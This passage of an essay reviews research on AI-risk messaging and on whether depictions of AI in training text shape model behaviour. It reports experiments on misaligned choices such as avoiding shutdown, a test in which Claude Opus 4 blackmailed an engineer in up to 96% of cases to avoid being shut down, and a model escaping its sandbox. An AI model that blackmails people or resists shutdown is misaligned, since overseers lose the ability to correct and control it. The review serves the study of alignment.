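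Making a danger feel personal can change opinions about policy, though not reliably. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cutting or supporting science funding, and the other, with 894, was about attacks on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's description, writing the stories made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on opinions about policy was 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment was about AI risk, so one on superintelligence could turn out like either.

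A sequence of topics may also work better than a single one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The message that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and they can't show whether the order mattered or whether people just liked some of the parts.

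Campaigners could take this as advice to talk about jobs even if they are worried about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues more or less recommend it, hoping that public demand will also lead to measures against the larger risks. Apart from any question of candour, this might not work. A law that protects workers from replacement by chatbots might do nothing to stop a laboratory from building a superintelligence, and voters who got the law they asked for would have no reason to keep pressing. A description of a risk also has to be accurate, and message tests measure only how compelling people find it.

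### Stories as training data

There is now some experimental evidence on Dario Amodei's worry that AI models could learn from fiction how an AI is supposed to behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several small language models from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text, along with passages about villains such as HAL 9000. For other models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total text, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in difficult situations. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted, for instance by avoiding a shutdown.

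| Training text | Misaligned choices, on situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The descriptions of AI in the training text clearly affected the models' choices. Adding stories of bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on situations the stories didn't cover, while adding good examples had a very large effect. After the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe, the model with extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest the bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to train away. But when they added such documents only near the end of the initial training, the harm did last.

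The experiment can't show how much of this is due to fiction. The text that Tice and colleagues removed included news and technical papers about AI safety, and their invented documents ranged from research papers to film summaries. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they only had to pick one of two written answers, which is much easier than carrying out a deception.

In tests with invented scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. In May 2026 the company said the source of this behaviour was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), says that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour through science fiction stories, according to *Anthropic blames dystopian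 sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*.

Anthropic's shorter summary, *Teaching Claude why*, is more cautious. It concludes that the behaviour came largely from the initial training, and that later safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had failed to discourage it. It doesn't single out science fiction. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that the training reduced blackmail, but not that bad stories had caused it. Because the model was trained on both the documents and the stories, the stories may not account for most of the reduction.

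On this evidence, novelists and people who warn about AI have little reason to hold back for fear of how their writing might affect models trained on it. Developers choose what goes into the training text, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in its test, but that its methods can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own in some other situation.
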